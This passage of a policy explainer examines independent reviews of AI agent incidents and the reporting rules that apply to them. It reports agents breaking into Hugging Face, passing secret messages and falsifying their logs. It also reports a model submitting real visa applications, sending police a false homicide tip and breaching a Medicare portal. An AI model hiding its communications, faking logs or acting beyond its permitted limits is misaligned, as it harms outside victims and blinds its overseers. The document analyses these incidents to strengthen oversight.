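| Withdrawal | A company could leave without the public knowing | OpenAI had announced the review, so it could not have left unnoticed |
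| Publication | No veto; companies saw a draft a week ahead | OpenAI gave feedback and could redact |

### Questions and dates

Readers of the Hugging Face review learn a good deal about the attack but little about whether it could happen again. The review's seven questions included which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they tried to conceal their actions. The reviewers did not assess OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies or whether the attack would have succeeded if OpenAI had left on the filters that it switched off for the test.

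The dates chosen for a review can weaken even the evidence within its scope. The review period ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July. The reviewers thought it unlikely that anything had altered the messages in a way that mattered, but they couldn't rule it out, partly because they had no transcripts from the week in between. A company gives up little by letting reviewers look outside the agreed dates to check that the records are intact.

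A narrow scope saves time. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The omissions matter less if the company commits at the start to a second review that covers them.

Another way to set the scope is to list claims that the reviewers will try to disprove. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. One of the four claims they will test, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is that models have not attempted this during internal use. One confirmed attempt would refute that claim, while a vaguer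 question, such as whether the models are well aligned, would leave more room for a reassuring answer.

### Who selects the data

For their first two visits, the Hugging Face reviewers had about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the steps in the break-in. This made the set useful for studying how the attack worked, but much less useful for working out how many agents took part or what the rest were doing, because the search was less likely to find agents that stayed out of the attack.

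The reviewers' first private report raised questions about how OpenAI had built its datasets, and their second noted that the data were incomplete. OpenAI invited them back for a third visit in mid-August and supplied 1,196 transcripts, this time selected by a simple search for agents that had interacted with the main message board. These overlapped with the earlier set, and the two together came to about 1,300 transcripts, more than four times the original number.

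With the wider set, Wijk and colleagues could estimate how much they were missing. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they judged that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Some transcripts had gaps, so they could read a bit over 90 per cent of that activity. The first set could not have supported figures like these because it covered fewer than 300 of about 1,200 agents.

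They also corrected a mistake on the third visit. They had taken a label that kept appearing in the messages for the name of a project phase, but learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of one agent that played a large part in coordinating the others. They may have learned this from the new transcripts or from OpenAI's staff. If they had published after the second visit, they would have misled readers about how the agents organised themselves.

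OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the extra data, and the reviewers wrote that it greatly strengthened their report. But the reviewers depended on the company agreeing to their request. A safer arrangement would let the reviewers write the search, and the company would run it and report how many records matched.

If the company insists on choosing what reviewers can access, the reviewers can at least publish what they asked for. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has negotiated this right for a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests that starts in early December. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI will decide on each request for further access, and Transluce will report which requests were approved or declined and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

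### Access to models

About 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model that the reviewers could not use. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and barred its researchers from using it. The precaution was understandable, but it meant the reviewers could only read what the model had done, not put it in a similar situation to see what would make it stop or go further.

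METR had asked for much more in July. According to The Decoder, it wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. To go further, it suggested retraining without parts of the data to see which parts had caused the problem. Experiments like these are the most direct way to find a root cause. Without them, reviewers have to infer the cause from the model's reasoning and what researchers tell them.

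For the *Frontier Risk Report*, each of the four companies let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. This access is closer to what METR wants for incidents, although none of the companies was under investigation for a particular failure.

### Access to staff

Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who helped them understand how the company had compiled the data. Apollo's staff will work under tighter rules. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, explains that OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees Apollo can talk to. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can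 ask to talk to people who aren't on the list.

The main drawback is that an employee with a serious concern can't raise it privately. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that reviewers discover their blind spots through interviews. She also objected that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the internal Slack messages in which staff discuss their work.

Apollo may publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. This rule protects OpenAI from rumour and honest misunderstandings. It also lets OpenAI keep an accurate but awkward statement out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits the report's conclusions.

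Employees also have reason to be careful about what they tell reviewers. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, which OpenAI disputed. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, written permission to talk to reviewers would help staff who are unsure what they may say.

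Anthropic has chosen a more open arrangement for the METR team now working in its offices. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company encourages staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

### Time

OpenAI first planned for the Hugging Face reviewers to spend two days on site. Even with six days, the three reviewers had only 18 working days between them, so each would have had to read about 72 transcripts a day. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so nobody could have read them at that speed.

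The reviewers therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing an early figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

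The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the incident. The reviewers found it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, which could make bad conduct look more innocent. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. A different company's model would have been a useful check, if OpenAI could let one read the transcripts securely.

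Accepting these weaknesses gave the public an outside account on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. Wijk and colleagues say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. With a few more weeks, they could have checked more of it by hand. A short first report followed by a longer one would probably have served readers best.

### Payment

METR took no money for the Hugging Face review but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate. Free model use gives reviewers much less reason to please the company than a fee would, provided they use it only for the review. But they still depend on the company to provide it, and this review needed OpenAI to raise the usage limits from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

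Anthropic will pay for some of its reviews. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced in September that Accenture, a consulting firm, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity for such work. But the two companies already run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

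Anthropic seems to accept part of this argument. It wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture could survive losing Anthropic's business, but the people in charge of the joint business group might still not welcome a harsh report.

OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, raises a similar concern. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and its findings will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make models safer, but it is weak evidence of independent review.

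A reviewer who refuses payment needs donors and can take on only as many reviews as they will fund. Brundage and colleagues want reviewers to disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also call for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but treat this as an unsolved problem.

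### Redaction

All the reviews described here let the company remove some material. They differ in how much it can remove and whether the reviewers can tell readers about the removals.

In the Hugging Face report, OpenAI limited the reviewers to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, citing intellectual property. The reviewers' private report to OpenAI had included more than 100. They paraphrased other excerpts and marked the paraphrases, so readers can see where the exact wording is missing. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model, and the reviewers noted the removal in the text.

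METR was less strict about marking gaps in the *Frontier Risk Report*. It mentioned a redaction only if it considered the passage highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it called that decision "a subjective judgment call". Companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and readers can't see where.

A marked redaction still leaves readers without the evidence. Anthropic cut most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. METR had a right to disclose the cuts, but Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that they make it "harder for others to check METR's work", according to ETV Bharat. He thought the cuts were justified.

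Anthropic has promised narrower redactions for the METR team in its offices, and may ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR may describe what kind of material it removed and say whether it agreed. This lets readers know whether METR considers a redaction reasonable or thinks it hides something important, while revealing almost none of the company's secrets.

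Transluce has accepted a broader restriction. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may publish results only about released models. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce finds a serious fault in an unreleased model, the public won't know, even though a warning would be most useful to outsiders before release.

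### Withdrawal and approval

METR let each company in the *Frontier Risk Report* leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. This probably made it easier to recruit four competitors for a process that nobody had tried before, but readers can't tell from the finished report whether a company with worse results dropped out. Suppose five companies join a review and the one with the weakest monitoring leaves. A reader sees four fairly good results and may conclude that the industry is doing well. A reviewer could prevent this by naming the participants at the start or, if they won't agree to that, by publishing the number that left.

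A company with a veto can also block a finished review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under such a term. Anthropic could block the review or cut any part of it. It cut nothing, and its comments didn't change the reviewers' conclusions. That speaks well of Anthropic's conduct in this case, but the public sees only the reviews that a company allows, so even a series of uncut reviews can't show how it would treat a damaging one.

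METR got better terms for the *Frontier Risk Report*. The four companies saw a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, but had no right to approve it. Advance notice lets a company correct factual errors, and METR made minor edits for accuracy during that week.

### What reviewers of a written argument can find

In 2025 METR also reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model might deliberately undermine the people or systems it works for. Anthropic shared existing internal documents without redactions, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. METR tried to indicate wherever its conclusions relied on evidence readers couldn't see.

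Being able to ask questions matters because a risk report contains only the evidence its authors chose to include. A reviewer who sees only the report can test whether its conclusion follows from that evidence, but has little chance of discovering what the authors left out. Jurkovic and colleagues worked this way in October 2026, relying solely on Anthropic's internal Risk Report for a review they described as relatively lightweight.

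A few weeks later METR reviewed another section of the same August report and had access to far more material, including the private version and extensive internal data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact this review too, but the public still learned of METR's doubt about the threshold.

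### Assurance levels

"Independent review" can describe anything from a few days with documents that the company picked to months inside its systems. Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to show how much confidence an audit deserves:

- AAL-1: auditors rely heavily on what the company provides, and can speak mainly about a particular system. The authors considered this the best current practice in January 2026, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally.
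- AAL-2: auditors get more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. The authors recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3: auditors take still less for granted and examine a wider range of the company's systems and procedures.
- AAL-4: auditors can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything that would materially change their findings.

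According to the paper, nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. The Hugging Face review shows why these levels are demanding. OpenAI stated that the transcripts it supplied were unredacted, and the reviewers saw no sign that this was untrue. To rule out deception, they would have needed to confirm independently that the transcripts were complete and unaltered.

By these descriptions, the Hugging Face review was probably close to AAL-1. The *Frontier Risk Report* had some features of AAL-2 because METR looked at each company's internal use and monitoring as well as its models, but METR still relied on what the companies chose to share. If the METR team at Anthropic gets the access it has been promised, its work could reach AAL-2.

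Brundage and colleagues also argue that an audit should state the conditions under which its findings hold, and that the findings should lapse when those conditions are no longer met. An accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks if the company changes the model. METR put dates on its *Frontier Risk Report* and warned that it expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months. The February finding therefore cannot be assumed to describe the models in use in November.

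The proposal has more than 40 authors, and several work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would gain work and influence if auditing spread. That is a reason to look carefully at how much auditing the proposal recommends, but the levels are just as useful for comparing reviews.

Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science doesn't yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies rarely make precise claims about the risk of losing control of AI and researchers have no settled way to measure it. An accountant checks a company's books against agreed rules, but an AI auditor has none to apply and may end up giving a personal judgement that readers can't check. If she is right, independent review can't replace publishing the evidence, because other researchers need it to work out what the rules should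 be.

### Can a review on the company's terms be independent?

Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what its four assessors investigate and gives each of them a different amount of time and access. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, and it chooses which employees Apollo may talk to. The magazine also calls the six-day Hugging Face review "not exactly a complete study". The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms it cites come from the companies' own announcements.

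Former OpenAI employees have made a similar case. thezvi reports that all three of the dismissed researchers, who had been closely involved with the Hugging Face review, think the new structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. Balesni recalled watching outside assessors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why they were negotiating at all when the chief executive, Sam Altman, had already promised access like an employee's.

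METR's disclosures may be the critics' best evidence. METR says in the *Frontier Risk Report* that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the process and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A reader commenting on METR's summary concluded that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

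METR replies that harsher treatment could leave the public knowing less. No company was required to give METR access, and if a developer invites reviewers after an incident and suffers for it, other developers will learn to keep reviewers out. Wijk and colleagues write that they were aware of this risk throughout, and that it influenced their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their findings and think the review set a strong precedent for future investigations.

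METR is probably right about the incentives, at least while access remains voluntary. The Hugging Face report was embarrassing for OpenAI, and OpenAI later agreed to further work with METR. But the argument weakens as models become more dangerous, because a company whose models are clearly dangerous has the most to lose from a frank review and the strongest reason to refuse one. Reviewers would then be under the most pressure to soften their findings when the public most needed a frank review.

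The pressure also gives METR reasons to leave out criticism of a company, but few reasons to invent any. A reader can therefore give a lot of weight to an unfavourable finding, but should check whether a problem was in scope before being reassured that the report doesn't mention it.

### What has come of the September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Because either one is enough, a company could hire an evaluator to run a few tests on a model without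 having its own decision-making audited.

Anthropic has done the most so far. On 15 October it announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and can publish without prior approval. METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. According to UA.News, evaluators in a middle tier see less but can also publish without permission, while those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's consent to publish.

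These terms have not yet had a real test. METR's November findings about the pace of Anthropic's research came from a separate project that began well before the pledge, as McCandlish pointed out. The embedded team's first report will show how Anthropic uses its narrower redaction rights when it dislikes a conclusion.

OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the assessment METR had proposed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord. thezvi thinks the programme plausibly meets the accord, but not Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees about the pledge, writing that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

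OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. That is reasonable for a first attempt, and short pilots can uncover practical problems before anyone commits to a longer arrangement. thezvi's more serious complaint is that none of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That check may matter more than another test of the model to someone judging a release decision.

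A second assessment could partly fill the gap. OpenAI and Transluce plan to conduct it over about eight weeks in early 2027 and to include information on how test results inform release decisions, but they have not settled the details. If Transluce can see the reasoning behind a particular decision and publish its view of it, the public will have an independent assessment of reasoning that system cards usually only summarise.

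State law could eventually take some of these choices away from the companies. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California has turned to a registry of auditors. A legal duty would ease METR's dilemma, because a company couldn't punish a frank reviewer by refusing the next review. It could still hire someone else, unless the rules limit its choice. A registry would help only if auditors had to meet a standard to join and could be removed for poor work. Brundage and colleagues propose a body with that power, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

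## Deciding which incidents must be reported, when and to whom

An independent review usually starts after the public has heard about an incident. Reporting rules should work sooner, because they require a developer to tell an authority about certain events within days, even if no outsider has noticed. These rules have revealed little so far. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, notes that the public learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government testers, the AI companies and the companies that AI agents had breached.

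Incident data is missing from public reports in large part because of how reportable incidents are defined. Developers have to report only events above a threshold, and some thresholds require a death or injury.

### What each rule covers

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds:

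- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their theft or alteration, that "results in death or bodily injury";
- harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic ...";
- loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury";
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

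A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

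A theft of weights or a loss of control is reportable by itself only if it injures at least one person, however dangerous the model is. Amendments to the bill added this condition to both clauses, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The deception clause is the only one that can apply before any harm has occurred, and it depends on a judgement about whether catastrophe has become more likely.

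An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act defined reportable incidents more broadly than the final law. An incident was reportable if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", which a spokesman for the bill's Senate sponsor said could include events that had not yet led to harm (San Francisco Public Press, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*). The governor and the bill's Assembly sponsor then agreed a compromise that replaced much of the text with California's (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that New York now uses essentially the same definition as California, as does an Illinois law that also takes effect in 2027.

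New York kept a shorter deadline than California. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has, according to IRMI, a publisher of risk and insurance guidance. The second trigger stops a company from postponing its report by putting off a formal decision. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room for argument about when the company knew.

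The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice adds deadlines for companies that have signed it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Infrastructure disruption has the shortest deadline, perhaps because it can spread while the authorities wait for a report.

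| Rule | Threshold | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident; two of the four kinds require death or bodily injury | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Essentially the same | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger | A state office; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority |
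| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Serious incident, including death and serious harm to health, rights, property or infrastructure | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office |
| US federal guidance (October 2026) | Control incident or near miss; no harm required | Voluntary | Centres at NIST and the NSA |

A developer that misses these deadlines risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation in California. In New York, the maximum is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. These sums are small for the largest developers, so the publicity and lawsuits that might follow probably matter more to them. California's penalty clause names only large developers, although smaller frontier developers also have to report.

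### The federal position since October 2026

No federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agent has escaped, according to Fischer and Presta. In early October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer adds that the task force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a way for developers to report them.

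On 16 October, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. Their document uses the administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" or SI. As quoted in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the document defines an SI control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator imposed to limit the task or ensure human oversight. An event that falls short of this is a control near miss if it created "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of an incident.

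This threshold is far lower than California's because an incident qualifies if an agent crossed a limit, whether or not anyone was harmed. Hoefer thinks the visa applications that an Anthropic model filed on a live State Department website fit the definition, even though the department processed none of them and its systems were never compromised.

The word "uninstructed" also leaves a gap. If a stranger hides a command in a web page and an agent obeys it, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it isn't primarily a control incident, though the difference may not matter to the victim. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, lists this among the document's gaps. The distinction helps engineers, because a manipulated agent needs different fixes from one that misbehaves without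 outside interference. But a company often has to investigate before it knows which kind of incident it has, so the category is a poor basis for deciding whether to send a first report.

Voluntary guidance can have legal effects. According to National Law Review, courts and insurers are likely to treat the practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct. SB 53 lets California designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for its own reporting rule if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses the substitute but fails to meet it violates the state law. The October document is unlikely to be designated while it leaves reports to the federal centres optional, but a later version with duties and deadlines could become enforceable this way without an act of Congress.

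NIST may publish a two-part update to its general incident manual, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and the other on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### Three incidents and their clocks

Readers need four times for each incident: when it occurred, when the developer detected it, when the developer notified those affected or an authority, and when the public found out. People often give a single delay instead, which can mislead. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. TechRadar reports that Google took roughly four months to confirm a Gemini breach that happened in May. If both describe the same breach, both figures can be right, provided Fischer and Presta count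 from the day Google knew and TechRadar counts from the break-in.

| Case | Occurrence | Detection by the developer | Notification | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | EU AI Office, by 18 September | 16 July, by Hugging Face |
| Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | By 9 October |
| Australian Medicare portal | Day 0 | About day 54 | Day 84 | By 23 September |

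The dates of the Hugging Face attack come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and *Fortune*'s coverage of it. For Australia, TechRadar counts 84 days from breach to notification. Fischer and Presta say notification came a month after discovery, which would put discovery around day 54.

#### Hugging Face

California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage did not approach $1 billion. The deception clause is the closest fit. Mission Local relays the finding that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The test measured hacking ability, so it was presumably not designed to elicit deception. The remaining question is whether the agents' conduct demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". An official could reasonably decide that it did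 not, because the target was one company and nothing came close to killing 50 people, or that it did, because agents that break into a technology company while falsifying their logs have shown two of the abilities that a catastrophic attack would require.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local he believed that SB 1047, an earlier bill of his that the governor vetoed, would have covered the incident.

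OpenAI did notify the EU, but the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation into the incident. Fischer and Presta doubt that OpenAI had to report it. The attack caused none of the harms in the act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding. The act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, also excludes models used for research before they go on the market. That exclusion may apply to the unreleased research model that ran most of the agents in the attack. The AI Office may therefore have faulted OpenAI for a report it didn't have to make, which could discourage other companies from reporting voluntarily.

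The date of detection may change too. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape before the attack. If the reporting period starts when staff reasonably believe an incident has occurred, it would have started before 20 July if they saw and understood the signs, but not if nobody noticed them.

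#### The tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic took 72 days to detect its model's false homicide tip and another nine to tell the police. California's SB 53 would not have required a report, because the tip injured no one. A false report of a killing could send armed officers to an innocent person's home, but the law's 24-hour rule covers imminent danger only when it comes from an event that already counts as a critical safety incident.

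The federal definition fits much better. The agencies' examples of control incidents outside cybersecurity include unauthorised communications with external parties.

Even a strict reporting deadline would have made little difference. Anthropic told the police on day 81, nine days after detecting the tip. A 72-hour deadline would have moved that to day 75, and a 24-hour deadline to day 73. California's 15-day deadline would not have changed the date.

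#### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent breached a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI sent its notification to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.

Under a deadline of 72 hours from detection, the Australian government would have learned of the breach around day 57 rather than day 84. The American state laws would not have required anyone to notify it, however, because the breach apparently injured nobody and ordinary reports under those laws go to a state office.

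OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen its law. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it proposed that developers monitor models in training or evaluation for "potential serious incidents", which it defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Mandatory monitoring would address the longest delays in the Philadelphia and Australian cases, which came before detection. But the definition is narrow: it would cover the Hugging Face attack, but it would cover the Medicare breach only if the agent could have reached confidential data. It would miss the Philadelphia tip, because sending a tip to the police doesn't require bypassing security controls.

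### Telling the people affected

The state laws mainly require developers to inform the state. Under SB 53, a developer could file a complete report with the Office of Emergency Services without notifying a company attacked by its agent. Other laws or contracts may require notice, particularly if the agent exposed personal data, but Fischer and Presta note that most known attacks did not expose any.

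The federal practices go further, advising developers to notify every party whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through on the way to its target, and to share timelines and transcripts with the people handling the response. A transcript is much more useful to a victim than a notice that an "incident" occurred, because the victim can use it to find out which password the agent used or whether it left a way back in.

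Developers also need to receive reports from outside, because the victim may notice an incident first. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. The agencies recommend that developers set up channels for such reports. In California, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal where both the public and developers can report critical safety incidents confidentially.

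A TechRadar article argues that the guidance still leaves victims exposed, because it is written mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. By the writer's count, about half of the incidents disclosed between July and October reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He advises potential victims to keep logs that agents can't alter, and to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim rather than as evidence. His company sells security services, so he has a commercial interest in the advice, but it is sensible because logs were falsified in the Hugging Face attack.

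### What a useful report contains

California requires a first incident report to include only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. That is reasonable for the first few days, when the company may know little more. But under SB 53 a developer that learns more "may" file an amended report and is not required to, so the state may never receive a fuller account.

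According to Kodama and Chen, the EU's code requires signatories to follow up with intermediate reports at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must include the chain of events, a root cause analysis, any patterns from monitoring after release, and the corrective measures taken or recommended.

With the federal practices added, a good final report would answer these questions:

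1. When did the event begin and end, when did the developer detect it, and whom did it tell on which dates?
2. Which model was involved, and was it in training, under evaluation, in internal use or on sale?
3. What had people instructed the agent to do, and what limits had they set?
4. What did the agent do, in order, and what explains each action it had no permission to take?
5. Which controls failed, and which one finally stopped it?
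6. Who or what detected the event: a monitor, an employee, the victim or chance?
7. Whom did it affect, and how badly?
8. Has the developer searched for similar events, and how many did it find?
9. What has it changed, and how has it checked that the change would have prevented the incident?

The public account of the visa applications conveys a lot in a few sentences. The practice form failed to load, so the model found the real one and submitted it 20 times across May and August. An outsider can see that the trouble began with an ordinary technical fault, and can ask whether other test environments contain links to live services. The gap between May and August raises the sixth and eighth questions. If a monitor had caught the first application, the later ones might not have happened.

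The number of similar events is especially easy to leave out of a report. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports his complaint that OpenAI had not given detailed information about dozens of others. A TechRadar article counts roughly 30 accounts disclosed by four companies but says the real total is probably over 80. Without a shared definition of an incident, readers can't tell whether these totals describe the same kind of event.

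For the ninth question, the agencies suggest replaying the recorded incident against the strengthened controls. They also recommend having people verify the key facts and using a model from a different family to cross-check them.

A developer can decide which incidents to report, when and to whom only if it has kept the evidence. The agencies recommend preserving model weights, saved stages of training, test environments, tamper-resistant logs and actions that the system rejected, as far as an investigation needs them. Rejected actions can show that an agent tried several forbidden routes before one worked. National Law Review warns that this advice may conflict with rules on deleting personal data, and suggests that companies resolve the conflict before an incident.

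### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI wants lawmakers in the American states and the EU to change their rules in seven ways:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable attribution, so that investigators can trace an action to a particular agent.
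5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second recommendation would matter most in Europe, where the status of research models is unclear. California's form already includes a question about internal use, so the main obstacle there is the injury requirement. If a state dropped that requirement for loss of control, all three cases in the table would probably become reportable, though lawyers might dispute whether one false tip counts as losing control of a model.

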